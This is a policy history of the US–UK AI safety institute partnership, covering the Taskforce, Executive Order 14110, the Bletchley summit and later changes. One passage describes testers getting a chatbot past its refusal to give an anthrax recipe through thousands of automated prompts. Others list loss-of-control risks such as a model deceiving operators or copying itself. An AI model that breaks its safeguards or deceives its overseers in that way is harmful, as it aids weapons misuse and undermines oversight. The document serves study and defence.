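# How the US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership grew out of the Bletchley Park summit

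## The British institute and the taskforce it came from

The British and American governments work together on testing advanced AI models through a partnership between their AI safety institutes. In April 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on AI, and on 26 October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would carry on its work. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, and Sunak launched the British one the next day at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024.

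In October 2023 GO-Science, the British government's science office, used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 therefore drops out of the category as better ones appear. British officials also used "advanced AI" to mean much the same thing. The British institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledges that people dispute both terms. The paper also extends the institute's scope to narrow systems, built for a single task, that could do great harm.

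An evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties: what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. It does not give a pass or fail result. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it declined, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company that made the model so that its engineers can try to fix the problem.

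A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what governments intend to do together. It is normally not legally binding, so either side can let the work lapse without breaking the law.

### The Taskforce

Ministers first announced a taskforce on AI in March 2023, in an update to Britain's foreign and defence strategy. They announced its funding on 24 April and named it the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge volumes of data and people can use for many tasks.

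The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about economic growth. The Taskforce was to spread the use of AI models through the economy and secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning a British capacity to use and develop these models that public services could draw on. Ministers planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and they expected the first pilots within six months. They cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. The release presents safety largely as a condition for adoption, since businesses and the public would not take up a technology they did not trust. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, went further, saying that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of such systems, and that the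 Taskforce would prioritise this.

The government modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines. It borrowed the expert chair from outside the civil service, the mixed team of officials and people from industry, the direct line to the Prime Minister, and the delegated authority to take decisions quickly. But the new body was functionally part of DSIT, as its first progress report explained (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The department's top official answered for the Taskforce's spending, the department's ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Any speed the Taskforce gained came from political backing and quick hiring, not from exemption from the rules.

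Ian Hogarth became chair on 18 June 2023. He was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still covered growth and adoption, but unlike the April release, it made safety research ahead of the summit the main job for the coming months. Because his investments created a potential conflict of interest, Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The New York Times reported that these included an early stake in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models he would be asking to test.

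According to the June announcement, AI companies had also committed to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, a commitment the later institute would depend on. Sunak later traced the institute to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street with the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalled them telling him that the pace of development had surprised even them. If his memory is right, they helped persuade the government that someone should examine their companies' models.

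On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluation, but in the same statement they still described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI (Parallel Parliament, 2023), so the Taskforce still had both purposes that month.

### What the Taskforce had built by 30 October

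Hogarth published two progress reports before the summit, both mainly about staffing. When he arrived in June, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years of experience in the field. Hogarth measured progress by the researchers' total years of experience. By 7 September, 11 weeks later, the total was over 50, and by 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 in its second report. The growth was real, but total experience is a rough measure of it, because a few senior academics can add decades. Hogarth gave no headcount in either report. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford.

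Other recruits came from AI companies and the small field of AI safety research. Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped run a large public red-teaming event that year, joined to work on social harms. Hogarth called persuading such people to enter government the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced, since it could not match what the companies paid. He also set up an advisory board that included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers, as well as the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

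The Taskforce relied on outside groups for much of its technical skill, and by the end of October it had 11 partner organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to find out whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research worked on models that might deceive the people overseeing them. The Taskforce had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would later allow Taskforce researchers to run larger experiments.

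The public had seen little of the research by then. For the first day of the summit, Hogarth promised 10-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

Access to the models was less settled than the earlier announcements suggested. Hogarth wrote in September that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had "already committed" to deep access. On 30 October, more than four months after the pledge, he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with the companies "to secure" it. He did not say which models his team had received or on what terms. He expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, which left little time to settle access.

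### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. The government published a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI the same day, and acknowledged in its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, that experts held a range of views about those risks. The Taskforce had started quickly, with an initial sum of money. Hogarth described the institute as a way to continue the same work over the longer term.

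The change on 2 November mostly divided up the existing Taskforce. The institute took over the safety research and the evaluations, together with the research team, the advisory board and Hogarth as chair. The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. DSIT kept those two jobs, which ministers had put first in April, as policy functions. Within about six months, safety had gone from one aim of a growth programme to the whole purpose of a separate body. The split also had a practical benefit, because the people who tested AI systems no longer had to promote their use. The government still expected safer AI to lead to wider adoption, though.

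DSIT promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that level of public money. The founding paper contains no figure for 2024 to 2025. The £100 million was an initial investment in the Taskforce, not an annual commitment. DSIT cited this sum as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, although in April ministers had intended it for infrastructure and public procurement.

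### What the institute was for

DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its three initial functions were to develop evaluations and run them on advanced systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to help governments, companies, universities and the public exchange information voluntarily. The research included work on evaluation itself, because testers can underestimate what a system can do. As part of the information exchange, DSIT wanted the institute to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the models. This allowed for partnerships abroad, although the paper contains no plan for joint testing with any particular country.

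The early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that help legitimate users but could also help someone to commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign or acquire a weapon.
- Societal impacts, such as biased outputs, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democratic institutions. Some of this work would have to wait until people were using a system, since it relies on usage data and reports of incidents.
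- System safety and security: how easily an attacker can break a model's safeguards or steal its weights, the numerical values that training produces and that make the model work.
- Loss of control, which covers a system's ability to deceive its operators, to copy itself, or to adapt when people try to intervene.

This is a wide range for a new team, and some areas are harder to test before release than others. A red team can try to break a safeguard in an afternoon, but AI's effect on public trust in institutions may take years to appear, and many other things also affect that trust.

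DSIT offered several reasons why the state should do this work. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Hogarth had warned in September of AI companies "marking their own homework". A university or a private auditor could also provide outside testing, so the stronger argument for a government body is that some tests require classified information. A tester needs such information to judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and DSIT argued that only governments could run evaluations of that kind. It added that ministers could not make sensible rules for a technology they did not understand.

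### What it could not do

The institute is not a regulator, and DSIT wrote from the start that it would not determine government regulation. It is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and it does not certify any system as "safe", for technical as well as political reasons. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one proves much less, because another tester with more time or a better method might succeed. DSIT accepted that evaluations might never reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities or guarantee that its safeguards work. It hoped they would at least give an early warning that would help governments and companies make better decisions.

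The institute needed access to a model even to issue a warning about it, and DSIT acknowledged that its research and evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems. The companies had made their June pledge to the Taskforce, and DSIT said only that it "will seek" the same access for the successor. The founding paper gave the institute no power to demand a model and set no penalty for a company that refused or delayed. A company could therefore decide which models the institute saw, how early it saw them, and how much it learned about their workings. On the day of the launch, Sunak also issued a statement, as chair of the summit, on what a smaller group of governments and companies had agreed about testing.

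Starting with a voluntary arrangement was defensible. It let the institute begin work without waiting for an Act of Parliament, and a company may speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish it. But the arrangement works only while the companies see some benefit in it, and they have the least reason to cooperate when a bad result would delay a valuable product.

### The institute since 2023

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which DSIT said reflected its focus on the risks AI poses to national security. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* confirms. He also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to house Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, which is why some descriptions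 now place the institute there. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a pledge of £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, and The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing in May 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million that October. These announced totals may overlap, so they cannot be used to calculate a yearly budget. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted just over 30 technical researchers. DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff in its last annual report, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) gave a similar number that October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. By then the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, far more than Hogarth could report in 2023. It still has no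 regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models. When Burnham warned on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

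## The American institute and Executive Order 14110

The Commerce Department set up the American institute to help it carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as Biden's order is titled, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects including visas, patents, housing, health care and the government's own use of AI. The parts that matter most for testing advanced models are section 4.1, on guidelines and test facilities; section 4.2, on reports from developers; and section 11(b), on work with other countries.

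### Guidelines and test facilities

The work in section 4.1(a) fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. Companies mostly follow NIST's guidance by choice. In January 2023, for example, it had published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to limiting the harm that AI systems can do. Biden gave the agency 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to:

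- write a companion to that framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and a second companion to its existing guidance on secure software;
- launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on abilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- set guidelines to help developers red-team their models;
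- help make testbeds available, which are facilities for running rigorous and repeatable tests.

Under this plan, developers would do the red-teaming and NIST would explain how to do it. Section 4.1(a) did not direct NIST to examine companies' models itself. Section 4.1(b) came closer to government testing by giving the Energy Department the same 270 days to plan its own tools for evaluating whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already held much of the classified information such tests need.

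### Reports from developers

Section 4.2 was compulsory for companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. By 28 January 2024, the Commerce Secretary had to require ongoing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model".

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material such as text without people labelling it first. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts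 to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition, as would a chatbot that could help a novice make a pathogen but refuses to. This is sensible because users sometimes find ways round a refusal.

This definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, and companies had to report planned training as well as finished systems. The order therefore used the amount of computation as a test until Commerce could set its own technical conditions. A company had to report a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

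A company that trained a general chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the main threshold, would have had to report it. The company would not have had to report a chatbot trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the threshold. But it would have had to report a model of DNA sequences trained with that same number of operations, because that is 500 times the biological threshold.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The interim rule covered any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training falls well short of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore learn about any cluster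 powerful enough to take a model past that threshold within weeks.

The developers' reports had to cover their training plans, who owned the model's weights, how both were protected against theft and attack, and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, a company had to send the results of "any" tests it had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none had nothing to send. Section 4.2 gave the government a right to information but did not require companies to let officials use their models, which a testing institute needs to do.

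The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require these reports. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

Computing power was a reasonable proxy for ability in 2023, because developers were making much of their progress by training larger models, but it has since become a weaker one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If Biden's interim threshold had still applied, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models that year. But Commerce could have lowered the threshold, because the order directed it to update the technical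 conditions regularly.

Since June 2026 Anthropic itself has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which would cover the general chatbot trained with 5 × 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks a 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, because the size of a single training run doesn't measure either.

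### Standards work with allies

Section 11(b) required the Commerce Secretary to lead preparations for a coordinated effort with "key international allies and partners" on AI standards and information sharing, outside military and intelligence matters. The department had 270 days to write a plan and another 180 days to report to the president on its first actions. The plan could cover terminology, data handling, ways of verifying AI systems and risk management.

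This gave American officials a reason to work with Britain, but the section does not name any country or mention joint testing of models. The order mentions the United Kingdom only in the name of a US–UK prize competition on privacy technology. Agreeing on standards can help two governments compare their results, but it does not oblige either to test anything.

### An institute outside the order

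The Federal Register text of the order does not mention an AI safety institute. Biden used the order to create other bodies, including a White House AI Council and an advisory board on AI safety and security at the Department of Homeland Security, and to ask for at least four new National AI Research Institutes. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the safety institute two days later, in a press release on 1 November. It said it would establish the institute through NIST to support the responsibilities that Biden had given the department.

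The institute's tasks overlapped with section 4.1(a) of the order. It was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, provide test environments for researchers, and develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. But the Commerce Department also wanted it to lead the government's efforts on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". This was a larger role than NIST had under the order, which was mainly to help developers test their own models. The department also said that the institute would work with its British counterpart.

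Congress had not created the institute by law, so a later Commerce Secretary could rename it, change its purpose or close it. The institute also had no legal power to test models. The reporting requirement was under the Commerce Secretary's authority and covered documents and test results, so the institute could examine a company's model before release only if the company agreed.

Funding was a separate difficulty. The order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard condition because a president can assign work to an agency but only Congress can fund it. The British institute also lacked a statute, but a British government normally has the votes in Parliament to pass its budget, while an American president has to bargain with Congress for every item.

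One advantage of keeping the institute out of the order was that revoking the order would not abolish the institute.

### Building the institute

NIST started by recruiting organisations, whereas Hogarth had started the British Taskforce by hiring researchers. On 2 November 2023, the day after the announcement, NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and other groups to join a consortium, which it called a core element of the institute. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement, a contract under which a federal agency and an outside partner work together on a project. NIST expected them to contribute models, data, infrastructure support, space for researchers and workshops, and expertise in fields ranging from AI measurement to economic analysis. It planned a workshop for 17 November and asked for letters of interest by 2 December.

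A consortium suited NIST, which had a small budget and long experience of developing standards with industry. It gave NIST access to far more expertise than the agency could afford to hire, but it also gave AI companies a part in deciding how to measure their own products. NIST tried to balance this by opening membership to any organisation with something useful to offer, including civil society groups. More than 200 organisations had joined by the launch in February 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

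The same month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly had been an economic policy adviser at the White House, where she helped draft the order. Tabassi came from NIST, where she had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework.

In March 2024 Congress gave the institute its first dedicated funding, up to $10 million within NIST's budget. Britain, by comparison, had initially put £100 million into its Taskforce. The American money would have paid for a small staff, but not for a programme on the scale that the November press release suggested.

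Even so, NIST met the main deadline. On 26 July 2024, the 270th day, it published both companion documents and the plan for work on standards abroad, and the department released software for testing how well AI models withstand attacks. The same day, the institute issued its first guidance, a draft on how developers can manage the risk that people will misuse dual-use foundation models. A month later it signed its first agreements to test companies' models.

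### Revocation and a new name

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement in section 4.2 lost its legal basis, and Commerce never finalized the quarterly reporting rule it had proposed. The follow-up report on standards abroad had been due on 22 January, two days after the revocation. NIST's published guidance had always been voluntary, so companies could keep using it. On 23 January, Trump ordered officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American dominance in AI.

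The institute survived as well, though Kelly left in February. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Much of the technical work continued under the new name. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The British institute had moved in the same direction that February. Lutnick also told CAISI to compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models, and defend American companies against what he considered unnecessary regulation abroad.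 The last task still left room for joint work with the British institute, because it is not a regulator.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity after officials were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. Some operators of critical infrastructure would also get limited early access. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, and Trump had postponed the signing after the industry objected to overregulation.

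Biden had required companies to provide information but had not asked for access to their models, which Trump requested on a voluntary basis. Trump's order explicitly rules out any system of licences or advance approval, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the government cannot block a launch. If testers found something alarming on the last day of the review, they could warn the company and other agencies, but the company could still release the model on schedule.

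The 2026 order also calls for a classified set of benchmarks that measure what a model can do, rather than a computing threshold, to decide which models to cover. NIST, the White House science office, the government's cybersecurity agency and others had 60 days to design the process. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, then decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". An official later said the administration had completed the voluntary framework, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

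Benchmarks could identify a powerful model that took little computing power to train, while Biden's threshold would miss it. But officials can run benchmarks only on a model that already exists and that its developer has agreed to share. A company can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, and can tell whether it has crossed a published threshold. If the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot easily check whether the NSA has set a suitable cutoff.

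### The centre in late 2026

The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

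The centre was still producing technical work. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It was the first benchmark from a partnership with the institute that Scale had announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. The questions are realistic, and they are ambiguous because the same process can make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

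The organisation itself was struggling. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his selection, as PYMNTS reported in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

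Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. ABC News did not report any case of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change without published evaluations.

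In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a Commerce Secretary could not close the centre without Congress. The centre would still need a separate appropriation, because an authorisation only permits Congress to fund it.

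## What was promised at Bletchley Park

Britain and the United States had agreed to cooperate on AI five months before the summit. On 8 June 2023 Sunak and Biden announced the Atlantic Declaration, a plan for economic partnership in fields from semiconductors to nuclear power. The Biden administration's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) has one main paragraph on AI, in which the two governments promised to speed up their cooperation, with a focus on safety. The United States also welcomed Sunak's plan to hold a global summit on AI safety in Britain that year, and committed to "attend at a high level".

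Neither government mentioned an institute or joint testing in June. The closest they came was a hope that the summit would explore ways "to evaluate and monitor risks from AI". Sunak needed American support because most of the leading AI companies were American, and a summit without their government would have achieved little. Bloomberg reported in *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that he had sought Biden's backing during his June visit to Washington. Biden did not attend the summit, but he sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

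### The summit

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups met at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. Britain had published five objectives in September. It wanted participants to:

- reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI;
- agree on a way to keep working together internationally;
- discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer;
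- find areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models;
- show how safe AI could do good around the world.

The first day was the larger one, with roundtables on different kinds of risk. Researchers from the Taskforce opened them with the demonstrations Hogarth had promised. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested a working-class background.

The meeting split into two sessions on the second day. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, chaired one for ministers from all the countries, while Sunak chaired a smaller one for AI companies and governments he considered like-minded. Matt Clifford, one of two representatives Sunak had appointed to prepare the summit, explained the arrangement to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

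At the two-day summit, all 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part in the statement on safety testing. The United States and Britain also made promises to each other.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The 28 countries included China, India, Brazil and Nigeria as well as the United States and its allies. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Clifford told MPs that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious beforehand, and that Britain had kept the declaration fairly general so that everyone could sign. New Zealand joined in October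 2024.

The declaration committed the countries to little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could include safety-testing tools and more expertise inside government. They accepted that their approaches might differ. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to meet it. Clifford confirmed that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

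This wider group's most concrete result was a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, from the Taskforce's advisory board, agreed to lead it, and the participating countries were to nominate experts. The declaration also allowed smaller arrangements, since the countries wanted their research network to include "bilateral collaboration", meaning work between two governments.

### The safety testing statement

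The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which Sunak issued as chair on 2 November, describes the companies' part in the summit. The governments involved were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, and the EU also took part. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine developers because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one.

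China took part in the first day and in Donelan's session, but not in Sunak's. Clifford denied that China had refused to sign anything. He told MPs that Britain had always intended to hold a session for countries with similar values and a history of security cooperation, because the testing would be "quite intrusive". He also argued that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. That argument has held up less well than the one about security, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek now release models that people in other countries can download.

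The participants agreed that someone should assess the risks of new frontier models both before and after release. Developers were responsible for testing their own models. Governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which means they could either run the tests themselves or get another organisation to do so. The rest of the statement lists plans, most of them heavily qualified.

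| Subject | What the governments set out | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Evaluations before and after release, for models developed in their own countries | Under their own laws, and with other governments "as appropriate" |
| Public expertise | Investment in the state's ability to test models and do safety research | "depending on their circumstances" |
| Results | Sharing with other countries where the model will be in use | They "will plan to" share, where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately" |
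| Staff | Skills exchanges and secondments, which are temporary postings to another organisation | They "will plan to" "explore arrangements" |
| Research | Collaboration on the science and techniques of AI safety | They "will plan to" "develop arrangements" |
| Methods | Shared ways of testing, and later shared standards | They "will plan to" "work towards" these, with standards "in due course" |

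The governments planned to look into secondments but did not promise to arrange any. They had good reasons to be cautious, since most had no institute yet and test results could contain trade secrets or information useful to an attacker. Britain made the firmest commitment, having launched its institute and tasked it with having an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

The words "developed within their countries" mattered a great deal for the partnership. If an American company was about to release a model in both countries, the United States would have the main role in ensuring that someone outside the company evaluated it, and would plan to share the results with Britain if it could do so securely. Britain would remain responsible for protecting its own citizens, but the statement gave it no right to test the model. Since most of the ten companies were American, Britain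 needed either a working relationship with Washington or direct agreements with the companies, and it pursued both.

### What the companies agreed to

In the statement, the companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing and shared an "ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice, but none promised to hand over a model.

British accounts were much firmer. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) said the countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. It also welcomed the companies' commitments to let the British institute test their models before release and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the result a "landmark agreement" and thanked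 the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. Clifford told MPs they could read in the statement that the companies had agreed to provide access, but the word "access" does not appear in it.

The companies may have promised more at the meeting, or in separate talks, than Sunak put in the statement. If so, outsiders had no text to hold a particular company to its promise.

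Clifford told MPs that testers should get a model in the same form as the public would. If a company planned to offer only a chatbot, testers could use that. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, the tests had to cover that too. If a company intended to publish a model openly, testers needed the whole model. The institute was not asking for full access to model weights at that stage. This was a practical compromise, but testers who have only used a chatbot know less about what someone could do with stolen weights.

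The terms also included "logging-free access", under which companies would not use the testers' questions to train future models. This mattered because the institute's questions might draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But Clifford said Britain was still negotiating the detailed agreements with the three leading companies, and that commercial secrets, intellectual property and security made them very complex.

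### What Washington and London promised each other

Raimondo (2023) made the strongest American promise in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*. On 1 November she announced the American institute and committed to "establishing a formal partnership" between it and the British one. She said the United States wanted to expand information sharing, research collaboration and eventually policy alignment around the world, but did not otherwise describe what the partners would do.

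The Department of Commerce was less specific in its press release that day. It said its institute would work with similar bodies in allied and partner countries, including Britain's, "to align and coordinate work in this sphere". The release does not mention a formal partnership.

In its fact sheet on Harris's visit, the White House said the American institute would "enable information-sharing and research collaboration" with its counterparts abroad, and referred to "the UK's planned AI Safety Institute". Both institutes were still only plans on 1 November, but the American one had no existing team like the Taskforce to build on.

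By the next day, Britain was describing the partnership as settled. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it had "agreed two partnerships", with the American institute and with the government of Singapore. In the same press release, Raimondo said the two institutes would work together "in lockstep" and called their coordinated efforts "only the beginning" of work on safety standards, testing and shared research.

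By then, Britain and the United States had agreed to form a partnership but had not worked out what it would do. Emran Mian, a senior official at DSIT, told MPs on 8 November that Britain was "already picking up the conversation" with the United States about how its institute might collaborate with the one the Americans "may create". Raimondo also treated her promise as unfinished until the two governments signed their memorandum in April 2024. She called it "the culmination of that commitment" in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*.

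The agreement with Singapore was more definite. Josephine Teo, its communications minister, named the Infocomm Media Development Authority, an existing government agency, as the British institute's partner. The two would build tools for evaluating frontier models and could draw on technology and data agreements their governments had signed earlier in the year. Other governments offered Britain support without a partnership. Germany said in the press release that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new institute.

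None of the four US–UK texts contains a budget, a timetable or a plan to test a particular model together. The governments also didn't explain how they would exchange a company's confidential information, which the institutes would have to share to use each other's results.

### The timing of the American announcement

Raimondo announced the American AI safety institute at Sunak's summit, a day before he launched the British one, which he had called the world's first. Harris gave a speech on American AI policy the same day, away from the conference, so that it would get more press attention. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive", since Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead.

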